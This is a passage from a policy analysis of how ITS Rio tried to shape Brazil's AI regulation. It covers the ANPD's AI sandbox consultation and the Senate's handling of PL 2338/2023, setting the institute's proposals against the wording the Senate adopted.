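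ITS Rio made several written submissions to the ANPD, Brazil's data protection regulator. Its *Regulamento de Comunicação de Incidente de Segurança com Dados Pessoais* (2023) responded to a draft rule on how quickly organisations must report security breaches. In *Regulamento de Transferências Internacionais*, it asked for a one-year adaptation period for new rules on sending data abroad. The ANPD's final rule, issued in August 2024, gave organisations twelve months to add its standard clauses to their contracts.

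That is the best match between an ITS Rio request and a data protection rule, but it is modest because it concerns a deadline rather than anyone's rights. A year is also an obvious round number, and any company with suppliers abroad had reason to want more time.

### The AI sandbox

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which organisations test a product under adapted rules. In late 2023 the ANPD held a consultation on a sandbox for artificial intelligence and data protection, separately from the sandbox articles in the AI bill. ITS Rio answered the consultation's 17 questions jointly with UERJ Reg., the economic regulation laboratory at the State University of Rio de Janeiro's law school.

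The ANPD had asked whether its regulatory sandbox should focus on machine learning, including generative AI. In *Sandbox Regulatório*, ITS Rio and UERJ Reg. argued that the authority can act on AI only where a system uses personal data, so the sandbox should focus on effects on data protection rather than on a particular technology. They recommended the approach of the Norwegian and British data protection authorities over Spain's, which focuses on AI itself.

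They wanted the sandbox open to companies of any size, public bodies and partnerships between them, though smaller firms could get priority in selection. They also wanted it to accept products already in use, such as a private company's tool that a public agency wants to adapt.

Their other main proposals were more specific:

- The ANPD had planned for the programme to last 18 to 24 months. They suggested allowing up to 36 months for complex technologies, and up to six months for training instead of one or two.
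- An expert committee, chosen through an open call, would advise on projects before the ANPD selected them. It could do so without knowing who the applicants were. The committee would publish accounts of its meetings, but the ANPD would make the decisions.
- Applicants would have to list every legal requirement that might affect their test. If the authority later found one they had left out, the project could be at risk.

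The hardest question was whether to suspend the law during a test. The two groups thought a sandbox could work without any suspension, by helping participants understand how existing rules apply. If the ANPD needed to relax any rules, they advised it to look at its own regulations first, because it might lack the power to suspend a statute. The ANPD could, for example, waive penalties within the limits of the test. Human rights and basic legal principles would still apply.

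This would reduce the risk for a company testing something new, but it would leave the people in the test with less protection if the company broke a rule. The submission addresses this by letting the ANPD exclude some groups in advance. The ANPD could ban tests involving children, or restrict some trials to services that businesses sell to each other. Participating companies would also have to say how they would reduce risks and repair harm.

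The two groups were less enthusiastic about using the sandbox to promote algorithmic transparency, which the ANPD had raised in two questions. They wrote that a sandbox should be open about its own process but need not make algorithms transparent, and that what participants disclose should depend on the audience, since regulators and the public need different information. They did think the sandbox could be used to test Article 20 of the LGPD, which lets people request a review of decisions made solely by automated means. Their position on transparency is defensible, but it also suits companies that want to keep their methods secret, and the submission repeatedly asks the ANPD to respect trade secrets.

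Two of its eight listed authors and reviewers were associates at Souza's law firm, Rennó Penteado Sampaio, as their biographies disclose. There is no sign that a client influenced the text.

No match has been confirmed between these proposals and the rules of the ANPD's pilot. A sandbox that only offered guidance on existing law would be weak evidence of ITS Rio's influence, because Norway already ran one that way. A 36-month limit or anonymous review by the committee would be much stronger evidence, because both would depart from the plan the ANPD put out for consultation.

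## The AI bills, from PL 21/2020 to PL 2338/2023

### A short bill and a panel of jurists

Deputy Eduardo Bismarck's PL 21/2020 was a short bill of principles and guidelines for artificial intelligence, with few specific rules. The Chamber passed it in 2021, and the Senate grouped it with two other AI bills. On 17 February 2022 the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, created a Commission of Jurists to draft a single text to replace all three.

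Fabro Steibel, ITS Rio's executive director, thought Congress was moving too fast. He described Brazilian AI regulation as *afobada*, roughly "rushed", in the title of an article, and made a similar case at a public hearing on 28 April 2022. According to the summary in ITS Rio's *Contribuição para tomada de subsídios* (2022), he questioned the bills' definition of AI, their rules on civil and criminal liability, their effect on the debate over data protection and public security, and whether their categories of "AI agents" fitted with the LGPD. The Senate had ordered the rewrite two months earlier, so his testimony cannot have prompted it. He may have influenced the new text, but the summary contains no proposed wording to compare with it.

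No ITS Rio director sat on the Commission. *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023) lists its eighteen members. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was rapporteur. Danilo Doneda and Bruno Bioni, who had both worked on the data protection law, were also members. The list doesn't give most members' employers, so one of them may have had a looser tie to the institute.

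The Commission heard more than seventy experts and received 102 written submissions. It also asked the Senate's staff to study AI rules in more than thirty OECD countries. ITS Rio was therefore one contributor among many, in a much weaker position than its founders had when they helped run the Marco Civil consultation.

### The 2022 request for a tiered law

ITS Rio sent its submission on 10 June 2022, jointly with the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard and the Nordic Centre for Internet and Society at BI Norwegian Business School. Much of the submission is an annotated reading list, and it contains no draft clauses. The three centres recommended the European Union's approach, in which legal duties increase with the risk and the law can ban the worst uses. They wrote that a chatbot might do some harm, but live facial recognition in public spaces could do much more.

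They also wanted the law to regulate the effects of AI rather than the technology itself, and to concentrate on effects that existing law did not cover. They liked how the European draft defined AI, with a simple formula and an annexed list that officials could update. They asked for sandboxes run jointly by several regulators, because one AI product often falls under more than one of them, and suggested leaving room for cross-border trials.

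Pacheco introduced the Commission's text as PL 2338/2023 on 3 May 2023. It regulates AI systems by tiers of risk, and suppliers must assess the risk of every system before it goes on the market. The bill bans systems that manipulate people subliminally in harmful ways, that exploit vulnerabilities linked to age or disability, or that public bodies use for abusive social scoring. It also lists fourteen high-risk uses, including credit scoring, recruitment and border control, which carry extra duties such as an impact assessment. Police could use continuous remote biometric identification in public places only under a specific federal law and with a judge's authorisation.

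The tiers are the closest match between the 2022 submission and the bill, but they are weak evidence of influence. ITS Rio presented them as a European idea, and the jurists had their own study of foreign law. At a hearing on 26 October 2023, Marcela Mattiuzzo of Ibrac, an institute for competition and consumer law, told senators that the Commission's report made its use of the European model explicit (Senado Federal, *11ª*, 2023, transcript).

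ITS Rio's more specific requests were less successful. The bill defines AI in a single article, without an annex, although it lets the authority add to the lists of banned and high-risk uses. It gives one central authority the power to authorise sandboxes. Sector regulators that run their own must notify that authority, which may comment. Under the bill, the authority and the sector regulators must coordinate their work in general, but they do not have to run sandboxes jointly, and there is no provision for cross-border trials. ITS Rio had said that the law need not settle these points directly, so it may not have regarded this as a defeat. The idea of sandboxes cannot be credited to ITS Rio, because its own submission cites their inclusion in PL 21/2020.

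It is harder to tell whether the bill met the request to regulate effects. The bill defines and regulates AI as a technology but attaches its heaviest duties to particular uses, as almost any risk-based law would.

### A different position in 2024

The Senate set up a temporary AI committee in August 2023, with Senator Eduardo Gomes as rapporteur. The Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, the official record of the bill, shows two directors speaking for ITS Rio at the hearings. Celina Bottino took part in a session on elections and information in October 2023, and Ronaldo Lemos in one on self-regulation in September 2024. Carlos Affonso Souza also appeared, on 26 October 2023, but as a consultant to Abranet, the Brazilian internet association. The institute's independence guidelines do not cover this kind of outside work.

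Gomes released a draft substitute text on 24 April 2024 and allowed two weeks for comments. ITS Rio finished its response, *Nota Técnica substituto PL 2.338/2023* (2024), on the last day. The note asked him to stop grading risks in advance and have each sector grade them instead, using evidence and regularly reviewing the results. It also proposed rebuilding the whole bill around competition, risk control and support for innovation.

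Two years earlier, ITS Rio had recommended the kind of system that it now wanted the Senate to drop. It gave several reasons for its new position:

- The risk rules had become more fragmented with each draft. They now sorted systems in three ways that could conflict: by the characteristics of the use, by the field of use and by the place in the supply chain.
- Legislators had shown no evidence of how likely or how serious the listed harms were.
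- Systems outside the top two tiers would still face more than twenty obligations.
- The federal audit court (TCU) had warned that the main AI bills could hold back innovation, and had suggested a more flexible method, similar to Britain's.
- High compliance costs would push successful small firms to sell themselves to large ones, which can absorb the expense.

Some of these are good reasons to dislike the 2024 draft, but they do not explain why ITS Rio had changed its mind, because it never mentioned its earlier submission. The two foreign centres that had joined the first submission did not sign the second. The draft had also changed since 2022, so ITS Rio may have liked tiers in principle but disliked the Senate's version of them, though it did not say so.

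ITS Rio had changed part of its position. It still accepted that more dangerous uses should carry heavier duties, and in 2022 it had already worried about lists that would be hard to update. It now objected to Congress fixing the risk levels in the law before anyone had studied each sector. Its specific amendments still followed the EU AI Act closely, although it rejected the Act's basic structure.

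Others had asked for sector-by-sector risk grading before ITS Rio did. At the October 2023 hearing, Adriana Rollo of the International Association of Artificial Intelligence complained that the bill treated nearly all AI in health as high-risk. She cited a Brazilian system that reads medical reports so that women with breast cancer start treatment sooner. She wanted people who understood each activity to assign its risk. Twenty-four business groups also urged caution over Gomes's draft in Fórum Empresarial's *Marco Regulatório da IA* (2024), dated five days before ITS Rio's note.

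Companies had an interest in fewer fixed duties, and on this point the institute was closer to them than it had been in 2022. But it also wanted stronger action against large technology firms that buy up or control new competitors.

The institute lost the argument over risk. Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024) describes Gomes's text of 28 November as keeping a risk-based approach. Gomes accepted further amendments before the committee voted on 5 December. Five days later, the full Senate changed only the wording of one article, so the approved text almost certainly kept that approach.

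### "May" or "must" in Article 46

Article 46 of the April 2024 draft said that the competent bodies "may" (*poderão*) authorise a sandbox for organisations that applied and met the requirements. ITS Rio proposed changing this to "must promote" (*deverão promover*) sandboxes, on their own initiative or for applicants. It also proposed a paragraph requiring the authority to guarantee the administrative and financial conditions for at least one sandbox.

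ITS Rio's change of verb would require a regulator to open a programme and find the money for it, whereas under the draft the regulator could wait for companies to apply or never open one.

Article 38 of the bill as introduced had already said, in almost the same words, that the authority "may" authorise sandboxes. ITS Rio was therefore asking for a real change. It made the request in writing seven months before the Senate voted, and in terms precise enough to trace.

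The stronger wording in ITS Rio's proposal came from Europe. The institute printed the proposal beside Article 57 of the EU AI Act, which requires member states to ensure that their authorities create at least one national sandbox and give it enough resources. Most of the aims the institute wanted to add, such as legal certainty and faster market access for small firms, come from the same article. Only one of its main changes to the bill's Article 46, the phrase about regulators acting on their own initiative, has no counterpart in the European passages it quoted.

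There is no confirmed match between ITS Rio's wording and the text the Senate approved on 10 December 2024, so the proposal cannot count as a success. Even a "must" in the approved article would be weak evidence of ITS Rio's influence, since any senator or lobby group could have taken it from the AI Act. The phrase "on their own initiative" would be much stronger evidence, especially alongside the guarantee of funding.

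The ANPD had opened its own sandbox consultation in 2023 without any such duty, as the Senado Federal's *7ª* (2023), another hearing transcript, records.

### Small firms, research, jobs and competition

ITS Rio wanted small firms and start-ups to have priority access to sandboxes. Pacheco's bill had already let the authority set different conditions for such companies, so the idea of favouring them predates ITS Rio's request. Priority access was a more specific request, but ITS Rio listed it among the features of the European law.

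The April draft exempted research, testing and development as long as the resulting system did not go on the market. ITS Rio called this distinction arbitrary and wanted the exemption to continue after a system reached the market, provided its purpose remained exclusively scientific. The bill as introduced had no general research exemption, so the Senate was already moving toward one before ITS Rio wrote. ITS Rio cited the AI Act again, but the clause it quoted covers systems "put into service" only for research and does not mention the market. ITS Rio's own wording was arguably broader, and if Congress adopted it, the match would be fairly distinctive.

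On jobs, the institute proposed changing the school curriculum and retraining workers through existing bodies such as Embrapa, the state agricultural research company. On 23 April 2024, fifteen days before ITS Rio finished its note, Senator Vanderlan Cardoso had submitted an amendment on incentives for AI research and professional training. Gomes accepted part of it, and he also accepted an amendment on training workers that Senator Alessandro Vieira submitted in June. Vieira could have read ITS Rio's note, but Cardoso's amendment had already put the idea before the committee.

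The note's proposals on competition were its most original part. ITS Rio drew on the work of Britain's competition authority to warn that companies controlling key inputs for AI models could shut out rivals, and that partnerships between the largest firms could increase their market power. It wanted faster procedures for antitrust agencies and software to monitor AI markets. The bill as introduced listed free competition among its foundations but gave antitrust agencies no new tools. ITS Rio offered to help draft the missing provisions but supplied no text, so later versions of the bill can't be checked for its wording.

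Its call for more support for innovation was much less unusual. Bruno Jorge Soares of ABDI, the government's industrial development agency, had told the committee in November 2023 that the law needed to include strong support for industry. ABDI estimated that only 2% of Brazilian industrial companies had reached the most advanced stage of automation. His testimony is in the Senado Federal's *14ª* (2023).

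### The request to publish the contributions

In its May note, ITS Rio also complained that the Senate committee had never reported which suggestions for the bill it accepted or why, unlike Brazil's central bank, which does this after its consultations. ITS Rio asked for a timetable of further discussions with a wider range of people.

Nine days later, ITS Rio's *Requerimento por transparência na consulta pública do Projeto de Lei 2.338/2023* (2024) asked the Senate to publish every contribution to the public consultation at once. The committee had received more than 2,000 pages in two weeks and extended the deadline to 22 May. ITS Rio pointed out that the Commission of Jurists had published all 102 of its submissions, and that the government had done the same with comments on the Marco Civil and the data protection law. It argued that the Senate needed to do little more than upload the files.

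The Senate does not appear to have done so. Its record of the bill includes a few outside documents from April and May 2024, including letters from artists' groups and comments from Ibrac, but no collection of contributions before Gomes's report of 7 June. Some organisations, including ITS Rio, published their own comments online.

The missing pages make it harder to judge anyone's influence, including ITS Rio's. If ten other groups also asked for "must" in Article 46, only the committee's staff would know. ITS Rio was asking for evidence that could confirm or weaken its own claims to credit.

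The request for more discussion was more successful. In June the committee agreed to hold more hearings, and it held three in early July and a fourth in September, where Lemos spoke. ITS Rio deserves little of the credit, because business groups had also called for debate and senators were asking to add speakers of their own. The institute had also criticised hearings, among other formats, for attracting too narrow a range of participants.

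### Groups that wanted stronger protections

Some civil society groups thought the bill should impose more duties. Cynthia Picolo spoke at the October 2023 hearing for Lapin, a research group in Brasília that belongs to the Coalizão Direitos na Rede. She said the law should spell out rights and liability as well as principles. She wanted developers to disclose how much energy their systems consume, and a regulator with the power to limit the systems' use of natural resources. She also argued that workers managed by algorithms should have a say in how the algorithms evaluate them, and that AI should preserve indigenous languages.

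Picolo agreed with ITS Rio that sector regulators know their own fields best, but she wanted a central body to coordinate them because she feared the rules would otherwise become fragmented. ITS Rio also spoke of fragmentation, but in criticising the risk categories. Picolo cited the sandbox as proof that the bill already supported innovation, whereas ITS Rio complained just over six months later that Gomes's draft had almost nothing on the subject.

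Just before the Senate vote, Data Privacy Brasil backed Gomes's final report but regretted the loss of some protections for workers and was alarmed by pressure from powerful industries. Its support was unsurprising, since its founder, Bioni, had helped write the original text. The approved bill is closer to these groups' position on the central question of risk grading than to ITS Rio's in 2024.

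### The Senate vote and the wait in the Chamber

The Senate approved Gomes's substitute text on 10 December 2024, with four senators recorded as opposed. PL 21/2020 and six other AI bills were archived. The Senate sent PL 2338/2023 to the Chamber on 17 March 2025, and a special committee there held twelve public hearings between 20 May and 30 September, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025).

The Chamber had not voted on PL 2338/2023 by June 2026, and in July a vote seemed likely only after the October elections. If the deputies amend the text, it will return to the Senate, so the risk tiers and the sandbox rules could still change.
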